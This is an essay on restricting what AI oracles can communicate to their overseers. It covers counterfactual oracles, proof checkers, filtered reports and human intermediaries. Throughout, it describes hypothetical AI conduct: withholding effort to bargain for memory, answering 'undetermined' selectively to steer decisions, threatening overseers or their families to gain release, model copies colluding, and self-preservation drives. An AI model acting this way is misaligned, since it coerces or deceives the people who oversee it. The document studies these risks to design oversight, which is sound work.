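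An experiment on conspiracy theories gives some idea of how much it helps to require an AI to be truthful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and told the AI to argue either for or against it. When the AI was allowed to lie, it could substantially change people's beliefs in either direction, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

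This is encouraging for questions where most of the evidence supports one answer, as it does for most conspiracy theories, because a truthful AI can say little for the other side. The scanner is a harder case because both designs have real faults, so the AI can argue against either without lying. Operators can limit this by asking for the same information about every option, such as its price, failure rate and three most serious faults, though the AI would still have to judge which faults were most serious.

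### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

The best evidence on slow, indirect persuasion comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

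Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation changed them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. If overseers responded the same way, a filter that blocked open appeals but missed every indirect one would still remove most of the AI's influence.

There are reasons to doubt that they would. The chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy, whereas an engineer may consult an oracle about the same system every day. The chatbot was also trying to change an opinion the participants already had. Overseers often consult an AI because they have no opinion yet, and they may have only the facts it selects to base one on.

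Velez and colleagues see less danger to democracy than earlier experiments suggested, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar argument about the US midterm elections. When one campaign sent voters messages from AI chatbots, only 1.7% replied. People in experiments have agreed to pay attention, unlike most voters. Overseers are more like the people in the experiments, since reading the AI's output is part of their job. A filter that blocks open appeals gives them some of the protection that voters get from ignoring messages.

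Overseers have one advantage over ordinary users because they know the AI may be trying to influence them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a warning of this kind on 60 UK policy issues. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card that said the chatbot meant to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. A simple label made little difference. Nobody can show overseers a hostile AI's secret aims, so their general suspicion may protect them only about as well as the label did.

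It is also unclear what a shift of 1 point would mean for an AI's overseers. Across 1,000 routine decisions that could go either way, it would change about ten, which might matter if each gave the AI slightly more influence. But it is little help in predicting how overseers would respond to a request to release the AI, which almost all of them would oppose at first.

More capable systems might be better at covert persuasion. The need to stay covert would still keep them from making nearly as many claims as the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against debaters, but they might be better at recognising the one fact that would change a particular person's mind and the best day to mention it. The 1-point figure can't rule this out because it is an average across thousands of strangers, on one economic policy. Operators who want to rely on it should first repeat the experiment with newer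 models and people doing technical work.

### Saying "undetermined" too often

An AI can steer decisions by declining to answer certain questions. Suppose a committee asks an oracle whether each of 40 proposed projects is likely to succeed. The oracle gives clear answers about projects that would increase its own use and replies "undetermined" about the others. A cautious committee will tend to fund the projects it has been told will succeed, and it may never notice that the oracle avoided the rest.

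Operators can check for this with questions they can already answer, such as 50 that touch on the AI's interests and 50 of similar difficulty that don't. If the AI answered "undetermined" to 15 of the first group and only 3 of the second, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The test works only if the two groups are equally hard and the AI doesn't recognise it as a test. It also can't show what the AI would have said about any particular project.

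Operators could instead require a probability for every question and score the AI once the result was known. A forecast of 50% would then be equivalent to "undetermined", but the AI would lose points for answering 50% when it had a better estimate. This works for projects that finish within a year or two, but for a question about the next 50 years, the score would come too late to affect anyone's decision.

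### Bargaining through the quality of work

An AI can also make a demand without putting it into words. Suppose a laboratory gives its flood-forecasting oracle more memory in March, and its forecasts improve. In June the laboratory takes the memory back, and the errors double. After a few rounds, the overseers learn that the AI forecasts better with more memory. If the AI was deliberately holding back, it has made them an offer through the quality of its forecasts, which no filter could hide without making the forecasts useless.

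Workers use the same tactic when they slow down instead of going on strike. The overseers would struggle to identify it here, because forecasting may really need more memory. They could test the AI on tasks where memory makes no difference, such as adding short columns of figures. If it also got worse at those in June, it was probably withholding effort. But a careful AI would do the sums correctly and hold back only on the forecasts.

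A more reliable defence is to break the link between performance and reward, much as the secret ballot breaks the link between a person's vote and any threatened punishment. If the laboratory sets the AI's memory for the whole year in January and keeps to it, poor forecasts in June gain the AI nothing before the following January. But the laboratory then could not add memory if a dangerous storm season made better forecasts worth having.

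Every schedule eventually ends, and somebody then has to decide whether the AI is worth its cost. They will reasonably look at how well it has worked. An AI that held back too much would risk being replaced, which limits how hard it can bargain. The limit is weaker if the laboratory has no other system that can forecast floods.

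## Can overseers use an answer that no decision-maker has read?

A filter is meant to block threats before they reach the overseers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is designed to leave the AI with no reason to send them, because the oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Operators can also give the AI's output to a proof-checking program, or to people who have no say in the decision, so that overseers can act on a result without reading what the AI wrote.

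### Rewarding only the unread answers

Suppose operators ask the oracle to forecast a number F, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle gives an answer, o, and a random draw determines what happens to it. Usually the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down, and only then read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure event. A machine then stores the answer, waits for the true figure, and scores the oracle without showing the answer to anyone. The reward is

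R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, and S is the score.

S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the highest score by reporting the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general form,

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o),

where g is any smooth curve that bends upwards and g′ is its slope. If the expected value of F is m, the expected score changes with o at the rate (m − o) g″(o). Since g″ is positive, the score rises until o reaches m and falls after that. A penalty equal to the squared error has the same best answer. If a company is equally likely to earn 4 or 10, a forecast of 7 has an expected penalty of 9, compared with 10 for a forecast of 6 and 18 for a forecast of 10.

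The oracle gets no reward outside erasure events, so its best answer depends only on the expected value of F within them. Nobody reads the answer in those events, so the answer can't affect F, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). The oracle therefore does best by answering E(F | E), the value it expects F to have if nobody reads its answer.

Suppose the oracle writes "Connect me to the internet or I will ruin the company" instead of a forecast. If an overseer reads this, the oracle has already received its score of zero and its episode is over, so even escaping would earn it nothing. If the draw erases the answer, a machine compares the sentence with a profit figure and gives it a bad score. An offer would be scored the same way. In the break-even formula, a filter lowers r, the chance that a threat arrives, whereas this design tries to reduce G, the AI's gain from a successful threat, to zero.

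The argument applies only to the part of the output that the machine scores. An oracle that writes "6" followed by a threat scores as well as one that writes only "6", so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the threat. Operators should therefore delete everything except the scored answer. They also have to keep the oracle from learning the result of the draw before it answers, and make sure that nobody reads the erased answers later.

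*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the reasoning with diagrams whose arrows stand for causal influence. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the world to the reward, so the oracle has a motive and a means to influence events. The design removes the arrow into the reward when people read the answer, by fixing the reward at zero, and removes the arrow from the answer to the world when a machine scores the answer, by erasing it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the design as two parallel worlds, with the reward depending only on the one where nobody reads the answer.

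A counterfactual oracle can give long answers, because operators can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. But a machine must be able to score every part. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if the operators actually test the treatment after an erasure, when they have no forecast to guide them.

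### Forecasts for 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company i earned 26 − i. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erasure events, in which nobody saw the forecast, so it learned what companies would earn if its forecasts went unread. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

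A company might earn 6 if nobody reads the forecast, but 4.2 + 0.6f if people read a forecast of f. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and once people read that, the company earns 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of forecasts that people read would look for one that comes true when they read it. That forecast is 10.5, the solution to f = 4.2 + 0.6f. Operators who kept replacing the forecast with the latest result would also approach 10.5.

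| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The forecast of 10.5 is perfectly accurate, but 4.5 of that profit exists only because people read the forecast. Nobody could tell from the oracle's record how much of the profit its forecast had caused.

Investors in this example might welcome the extra profit, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a trusted oracle could also earn the full reward by predicting that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, if the prediction itself bankrupts the company. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions has an incentive to predict whichever outcome it can bring about most reliably.

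### Other oracles can undo the erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke say operators must not ask another oracle after an erasure, though they still need a forecast and may be tempted to. If people turn to a backup oracle that forecasts 6 for the same company, the company earns 7.8, so the original oracle does best by forecasting 7.8. If the backup also has a backup, the original oracle's best answer rises to 8.88. With a long enough queue of backups, it approaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent.

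A backup also makes threats worthwhile again. Before the original oracle is scored, people read the backup's answer, which could include a threat made on the original's behalf. The backup earns no reward for this, but two copies of the same model might cooperate anyway.

The same thing can happen without a backup. If two banks run separate counterfactual oracles on one market, traders still read one oracle's forecast when the other's is erased. Each oracle then learns from events that the other has influenced. The banks could use a shared random draw so that both forecasts are erased together, but every competitor with an oracle would have to join.

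### A forecast for a world that no longer exists

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a forecast made on the premise that nobody will read it describes the wrong world, because the premise is false once someone does. The overseers could instead ask for a forecast that stays true once people know it, but there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Answers of 10% and 90% would both prove accurate, so the oracle's choice between them would determine her chance of success.

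Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. Under some conditions on how people react, the range runs from the outcome with no forecast to the self-fulfilling outcome that people would reach by repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5. For the startup, a range that includes every self-fulfilling answer runs from 10% to 90%, which tells the founder very little. The rule leaves the oracle no choice among self-fulfilling answers, but it relies on honest estimates of how people would react to each possible report, and only the estimate for the report they actually receive can be checked against what happens.

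Heitzig's objection matters less when overseers ask about dangers. Holtman (2021) observes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An engineer who asks which dam will fail wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer, and the unread forecast comes close to describing that.

Holtman also proposes a version in which real people always receive the answer. The erasure happens only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle works out its best answer for that imagined world, and the operators then read it in the real one. But the oracle never observes what people do after seeing a blank screen. Holtman suggests that it could learn this from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. To forecast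 a company's profit, for instance, it could use data from weeks when people had asked only about river levels.

If operators tell a predictive system to assume that nobody will read its output, the system might infer a strange reason, such as an evacuated laboratory, and forecast accordingly. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), if the assumption contradicts the system's training data outright, any probability could appear valid. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a more ordinary explanation, in which people have committed to ignoring the output whenever a true random number generator produces a certain number. A deceptive AI can't influence such a generator, and actually erasing some outputs would make the explanation familiar.

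### A proof that only a program reads

A proof checker lets overseers use an AI's proof without anyone reading it. People state a theorem in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact meaning. The AI submits a proof, and a program tests each step against fixed rules. The program returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. The operators then destroy the proof, so nobody receives any bribe the AI has written into the comments.

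The AI has little control over the one bit that people see. If the theorem is false, no valid proof exists, and a sound checker cannot return 1. If it is true, the AI can produce a 1 by proving it or a 0 by failing or refusing. Overseers can trust a 1 even from a hostile AI, but they learn very little from a 0. They can also ask for a proof of the theorem's negation. Two zeros might mean that the problem is too hard, that neither statement has a proof, or that the AI is holding back.

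The design assumes nothing about the AI's motives, except that the AI may have a reason to refuse. As with selective "undetermined" answers, the AI could favour one of two bridge designs by proving that one safe and sending nothing about the other. Operators can limit this by deciding in advance which questions to ask and what to do after each result.

The checker has to be correct, because a hostile AI would look for an error that let it prove a false statement, or for a flaw in the software that opens its file. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep the checker small enough to inspect line by line. The assumptions they supply must also be consistent, because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything.

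Errors in the theorem are harder to catch. Suppose engineers ask for a proof that a control program will never let the water behind a dam rise above 5 metres. A program that leaves the gates permanently open would satisfy the theorem and flood the town downstream. The proof would be valid, so the checker would correctly return 1. People also have to choose the theorem themselves, because an AI that suggested theorems would again have a channel to them. Some critics accept that the design is safe but call it useless without such suggestions.

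### Interactive proofs

Some claims are easy to verify from a short piece of evidence. For example, the AI can show that 8,051 is not prime by giving its factors, 83 and 97. But a claim that no delivery route is shorter than 400 kilometres may have no proof short enough to check. In an interactive proof, the AI instead exchanges messages with the checker and has to answer questions it can't predict.

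For example, suppose somebody wants to convince a colour-blind checker that two pens have different colours. The checker puts the pens behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who can see a difference always knows, but someone shown identical pens has to guess, and has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. The test works only if the checker keeps the coin tosses secret.

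Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast checker with secret random numbers can use this method to verify the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. The checker can then report one bit, as before, and destroy the messages. The AI may need far more computation to convince the checker than to find the answer, which could make the method impractical.

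Operators can also build a whole design from such answers. They specify what the design has to do and ask for the shortest one that qualifies, or the first in dictionary order if several have the same length, so exactly one design fits. If it has at most 1,024 bits, operators can find its length with about ten questions and its contents with one more question per bit. Some of the answers will be that no valid design starts a certain way, a claim that may need an interactive proof.

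An ordinary yes/no oracle could use a similar series of questions to dictate its own plan, but here the specification determines every bit, so the AI can only answer correctly or stop. The finished design may still be dangerous, because the shortest program that satisfies a flawed specification could do harm by accident. Engineers should test it as they would any design from an untrusted source.

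### Readers who cannot decide

Most questions for an oracle aren't theorems, so somebody has to read an answer in prose. Operators can give that job to someone who doesn't make the decision, much as a business can leave its debtors' pleas to a collection agency. Suppose an oracle reports on whether a laboratory should buy more servers. A reader with no authority over the AI reduces the report to a cost, an expected saving and a recommendation. A committee then votes based on that summary, without ever seeing the report.

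The AI can still threaten the reader's family, as it could with reviewers of blocked outputs, and this reader controls what the committee knows. If the reader gives in and recommends the servers, the committee buys them because it thinks the advice is good. The AI can therefore coerce the committee's decision without threatening any of its members.

Separating the reader from the decision-maker helps more against demands the reader can't meet, such as release. The AI would have to persuade the reader to deceive or threaten somebody else, which takes longer and gives colleagues more chance to notice. The arrangement therefore assumes that the reader alone can't grant anything the AI wants, which is more plausible for release than for a slightly larger budget.

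Using several readers makes a false recommendation less likely, but the result depends on how the laboratory combines their views. The table assumes that each reader gives in to a threat one time in five, independently of the others.

| Rule | AI gets a bad proposal recommended | AI gets a good proposal rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 20% | 20% |
| Two readers, both must recommend it | 4% | 36% |
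| Three readers, all must recommend it | 0.8% | 49% |
| Three readers, majority decides | 10% | 10% |

If all three readers must agree before the laboratory acts, the AI has to frighten all of them to get more servers, but only one to stop a safety upgrade. The laboratory could require unanimity for proposals that give the AI more, and act on a single recommendation to restrict it. The AI would then have a 0.8% chance of getting either result. But three people would now be reading threats instead of one, and there is a 49% chance that at least one of them would give in, even if the laboratory made the right decision.

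A machine reader is immune to some threats that work on people, such as threats against their families. But Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom objected in *Thinking inside the box* that placing an interpreter AI between the oracle and people adds no security. An interpreter that can follow a superhuman oracle's reasoning is itself a powerful AI, so operators have to decide whether to trust its summaries. The oracle may be able to mislead a much less capable interpreter as it would a person. This objection doesn't apply to the proof checker, because checking a step takes no judgement.

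The objection is strongest when the interpreter writes its own prose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a narrower role for the extra system. One instance of a predictive AI answers the question, and a second, which cannot change the answer, estimates whether showing it to people would cause harm. This prevents the second instance from adding a threat of its own. That instance must still detect the first one's threats, and two instances of one system may share blind spots or aims.

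### What the AI has to want

The counterfactual oracle depends most heavily on the AI's motives, because overseers read nearly all of its answers (99% of them, if the draw erases 1%). An AI that cares only about its reward for the current episode gains nothing when overseers read an answer, but an AI that wants to be free for other reasons might gain a great deal.

Suppose an oracle values its release at G, and an overseer who reads a threat gives in with probability p. If an erasure occurs, with probability e, a threat in place of a forecast lowers its score by L. Ignoring any cost of carrying the threat out, the oracle does better by threatening if

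(1 − e) × p × G > e × L.

If 1% of answers are erased and overseers give in one time in five, the threat is worthwhile for the oracle when G is more than about a twentieth of L. If 50% are erased, G has to be more than five times L. Frequent erasures would therefore deter an oracle with modest outside aims, but at that rate overseers would lose half of its answers.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in terms of ordinary machine learning, treating an erasure event as an episode that the operators randomly select for training. Engineers could train a current model this way, but as with any episodic reward, the model might still have longer-term aims. Training would not penalize those aims if the model forecast accurately in the selected episodes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise warns that a system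 with goals beyond the current episode may have an incentive to manipulate people even if it is asked about a world in which nobody sees its predictions.

Rare threats would also be hard to train away. Suppose an oracle makes threats only when it learns that its operators plan to replace it, and it does so in 20 answers. If the draw erases 1% of answers and only erased answers are scored, there is an 82% chance that none of those 20 answers is scored and training never penalises the threats.

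Everitt and colleagues assume that a trained system keeps acting as if it were maximising its training reward after the rewards stop. They defend this as a good way to predict behaviour, but accept that it doesn't suit every safety question. Today's language models go through several kinds of training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Further training then rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. Training such a model on a few thousand scored forecasts might improve its forecasting without removing those drives. Its operators can't rely on the single-episode assumption, and should keep the format restrictions and filters they would use for any other oracle.

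Bengio and colleagues propose building a predictor that never acquires such aims. Its training data would separate established facts from claims, so that "the drug is safe" would appear as "the manufacturer said that the drug is safe". The predictor would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and its developers would never reward it, or choose between versions of it, according to what happened after people used its answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

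C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training score, before training favours any of them, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Those figures are invented, and the result is reassuring only if both quantities really are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing them.

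The predictor's basic output is a probability, which can't express a threat, but the system can also show people the statements behind its estimate. One sentence can be enough to threaten an overseer, so operators who use those statements would still need to filter them.

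## How much usefulness do these restrictions cost?

A proof checker that reports a single bit leaves an AI almost no way to bribe or threaten anyone, but it also discards nearly everything the AI has worked out. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote about this problem, Alice keeps restricting an oracle and Bob keeps finding another danger, until they reach a system that Bob considers safe but useless.

### From an oracle to a single bit

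Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety still depends on giving it the right goals, and that it would do less good than an AI that could act in the world. If it were only 0.01% safer, he says, it wouldn't be worth building. Alice moves the AI to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers. Bob worries that it could alter other radio waves leaving the chamber, so she runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He says it could still manipulate the people who read its answers, since it might learn a lot about them from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits, sent at fixed times.

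Alice would use those bits to ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that a hostile oracle could choose the policy that helps a later hostile AI. Alice finally lets the oracle submit only proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A checker outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it.

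Bob thinks this restricted system might work, but he can't see what it is for. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and he asks how that would save the world. Nobody knows how to do enough good with such a system, which Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe but useless*, compares to scissors so blunt that they can cut only clay.

### What Bob means by useless

Bob's standard is that an AI must be able to change how much danger the world faces from AI. *Relevant limited AI* justifies this standard by arguing that humanity can't coordinate well enough to build only harmless systems forever, so a safe AI that does nothing to stop others building dangerous ones leaves the main problem unsolved. Nobody has yet described a plan that would prevent a catastrophe using only knowledge of which theorems are provable.

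Alice replies that the oracle might take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but he expects his own field to advance by only a week or a month. He works on the theory of safe AI, where researchers spend most of their time thinking up theorems and rarely know in advance which one they need. When Alice proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems, he answers that this would give it many ways to influence how people design future AIs.

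A cure for cancer would also be useless by Bob's standard, and someone who expects many modest improvements to reduce the danger has no reason to adopt that standard. Bob's experience also comes from exploratory research, whereas engineers often know exactly what they want to prove. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta mentions chip designers who use formal proof to confirm their designs, and French researchers who have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. An engineer who needs to know that a chip multiplies correctly gets most of what she wants from the single word "proved".

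### Alice's example comes true

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how regularly prime numbers occur. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. Nobody could yet read it as an argument, so mathematicians were briefly in almost the position that Alice's oracle would have put them in, with the main difference that they had the proof file.

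A bare "proved" would have kept one substantial benefit. Many results depend on the Riemann hypothesis, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that mathematicians can formalise them in Lean by assuming it. A trustworthy "proved" would turn all of them into unconditional theorems at once. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, puts the number of papers that assume the hypothesis in the hundreds or thousands. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports what Ono and others said when interviewers asked them, before the announcement, how they would feel about a verified proof that nobody understood. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that a proof too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime would strengthen a belief he already held, but wouldn't much change his life as a mathematician.

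The rest of the value depended on having the proof itself. Srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that within days a team in Zagreb had used its own AI tools to turn the code into an article that people could follow. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a six-page account that Olga Holtz of Berkeley published on 2 December. Holtz shows that the hypothesis must be true if a certain weighted sum over prime numbers, sampled at fourth powers, stays below a given bound, but she leaves the proof of the bound to the Lean code.

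Bob's complaint that the hard work lies in thinking up theorems also applies to Holtz's note. An oracle could have confirmed the bound with a single bit, and six readable pages would have supplied the rest, which at first seems to favour Alice. But somebody would have had to ask about that particular sum, and finding the right question was a large part of the discovery.

A much shorter output might still have conveyed the main idea. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said some weeks later that he had condensed the proof's argument to half a page. However, an output of that length could still easily contain a bribe.

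### Do mathematicians want answers or understanding?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed that September. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warn that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy fertile ground. Alice's oracle produces only such statements, so if the signatories are right, it would solve problems without giving mathematicians most of the understanding they seek from solving them.

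In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the declaration. He argues that what counts as understanding changes over time, and that some human proofs already exceed what any one person can absorb. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof ran to 15,000 pages when Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* (1985) described it. Nguyen expects a "village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI systems produce. That answers the medallists' worry about long proofs, but it doesn't help Alice, because her mathematicians would have nothing to interpret.

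Her oracle would be even less useful for a theorem that people had already proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to check a result that Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project with the same aim, was already 99.9% sure that Wiles was right, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A bare "proved" would have removed his remaining 0.1% of doubt. It would also have shown that machines can now formalise modern research, which Buzzard considers the real news.

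The filter would have discarded 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard told Anthropic that such work is now robust enough for others to build on. Operators could in principle have asked an oracle about each theorem separately. But people gave the agents only occasional instructions, so the agents must have chosen most of those statements themselves.

A one-bit answer keeps more of its value when people have already written the statements and the arguments. Mehta reports that Axiom Math, a start-up, used AI agents to check the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Readers of the Stacks Project already have proofs they can understand, and mainly want to know whether they can rely on them. They could learn that from a "proved" beside each theorem, provided somebody had translated the theorem correctly into Lean. If the checker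 returned a 0 instead, they wouldn't know whether the published proof had a gap, or where to look for one.

The events of 2026 therefore count against the word "useless", but not against Bob's verdict when it is judged by his own standard. Nobody has explained how knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true makes AI less dangerous. Yudkowsky took the proof as an alarming sign of what AI could now do, and Understanding AI quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium.

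### What each method allows

Most operators want help with something other than theorems. The table compares the main methods on the assumption that each one works as designed.

| Method | Tasks it permits | What it excludes | Appeals it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of answers | Choosing among options that people have vetted | Reasons and new options | Explicit offers and threats, unless the question contains one |
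| Machine-screened prose | Reports, explanations and plans | Harmless text that the filter blocks by mistake | Most explicit appeals, but few hints and no one-sided choice of facts |
| Counterfactual oracle, with all but the scored answer deleted | Forecasts that a machine can score later | Explanations, and questions that take decades to settle | Explicit appeals, and steering too if the AI cares only about its score |
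| Proof checker | Confirming theorems that people have written | The ideas in the proof, and any question that isn't a theorem | Everything except a refusal to prove something |
| Summary by a reader with no authority | Almost any written work | Details that the reader leaves out | Direct appeals to the decision-maker, but none to the reader |

The methods that block the most appeals also require people to do the most work beforehand. Somebody has to write the list of answers, decide how to score a forecast, or state a theorem. Screened prose lets the AI contribute ideas that nobody had thought to ask about, but it also lets through the most varied attempts at influence.

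### Choosing among ten drugs

Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate drugs, exactly one of which works, and can test only one. Choosing at random succeeds 10% of the time. An honest oracle that picks the right drug 80% of the time can communicate its choice with a ten-option answer, which carries only 3.3 bits.

A full report lets the scientists check the oracle's reasoning. Suppose the oracle is wrong 20% of the time, the scientists notice half of its mistakes, and the report's second choice is then right half the time. The full report raises their chance of success by 20% × ½ × ½, or 5 percentage points. Suppose also that screening stops 99% of offers but deletes 1% of harmless reports, leaving the scientists to choose at random. All these figures are invented.

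| What the scientists receive | Chance that the trial succeeds | Chance that an offer in the output reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0% |
| One of ten names | 80% | 0% |
| Screened report | 84% | 1% |
| Full report | 85% | 100% |

In this example, the ten-option answer provides 70 of the 75 percentage points that the oracle can add. Operators could get more from the oracle without allowing any prose by asking it to rank all ten drugs, which takes 21.8 bits. If the laboratory could afford a second trial, and the oracle's second choice was right half the time when its first was wrong, the laboratory would succeed 90% of the time.

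A hostile oracle could name a drug that doesn't work, and the scientists would have no reasoning to check. Judged only by the chance of a successful trial, asking the oracle would still be the better choice unless they thought sabotage more than 87.5% likely. A report would give them reasoning to check, but it would also let the oracle argue for the wrong drug. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who talked with persuasive AIs could rarely tell accurate claims from false ones, so scientists might overestimate how much the reasoning protects them.

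The comparison favors the fixed list because it assumes that the right answer is on it. Operators could add "none of these" in case none of the ten drugs worked, but they couldn't add "change one side chain on the fourth molecule" unless somebody had already thought of it. For a disease with no treatment, that suggestion might be worth far more than the 5 points separating a name from a full report.

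### Why operators loosen filters

People who use a filtered AI wait for its reports, lose some to false alarms, and get answers without reasons. They notice these drawbacks every day, but they can't see most of the benefit because they never read the offers and threats that the filter stops. After a year without incidents, a manager could easily conclude that the laboratory no longer needs the filter.

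The growing use of AI agents makes this temptation stronger. Anthropic's Fermat project generated about six billion tokens in 11 days. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34 years to read them all. Even spending one minute on each of the 29,500 theorems would have taken one person more than 20 days of nonstop work, nearly twice as long as the project.

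Restricted formats would also have interfered with how the agents worked together. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a shared platform that recorded how the theorems depended on one another and described each one in plain language. An agent that could pass on only "yes" or "no" would have had little use for those descriptions. False alarms also add up over long tasks. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of steps, an agent that needs 100 steps in a row has a 37% chance of finishing uninterrupted.

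A delay hurts a company more when it has competitors. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that thousands of agents working in parallel for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. A two-day review would have added more than half to the 88 hours. The medallists complain that companies often rush to announce such solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up. A company that won't wait for a write-up may also be unwilling to wait for a filter, though a race for mathematical credit is only indirect evidence of how it would treat a safeguard.

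Some institutions do resist pressure to relax their rules. The Next Web reports that Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, doesn't currently accept reviews by AI, so none of the 13 million lines can enter it. Its reviewers have a backlog of around 3,000 submissions. A community library loses little by making people wait, but a company may lose customers or a discovery to a rival with a looser filter.

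### Strict filters for a few decisions

Operators are more likely to keep a strict filter if it rarely gets in their way. Suppose a laboratory takes an AI's advice on 10,000 decisions a year, and 50 of them concern the AI's own access, resources, replacement or oversight. If preparing a fixed list of answers takes an hour per decision, restricting all 10,000 would take 10,000 hours, about what five or six people work in a year. Restricting only the 50 would take one person little more than a week.

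Those 50 decisions are also the ones where an AI has the most to gain from a threat, so they need the lowest leak rate. The laboratory loses little useful advice by being strict here, because it has good reason to distrust an AI's opinion on whether to release that AI. For many of these decisions, the laboratory doesn't need to ask the AI anything.

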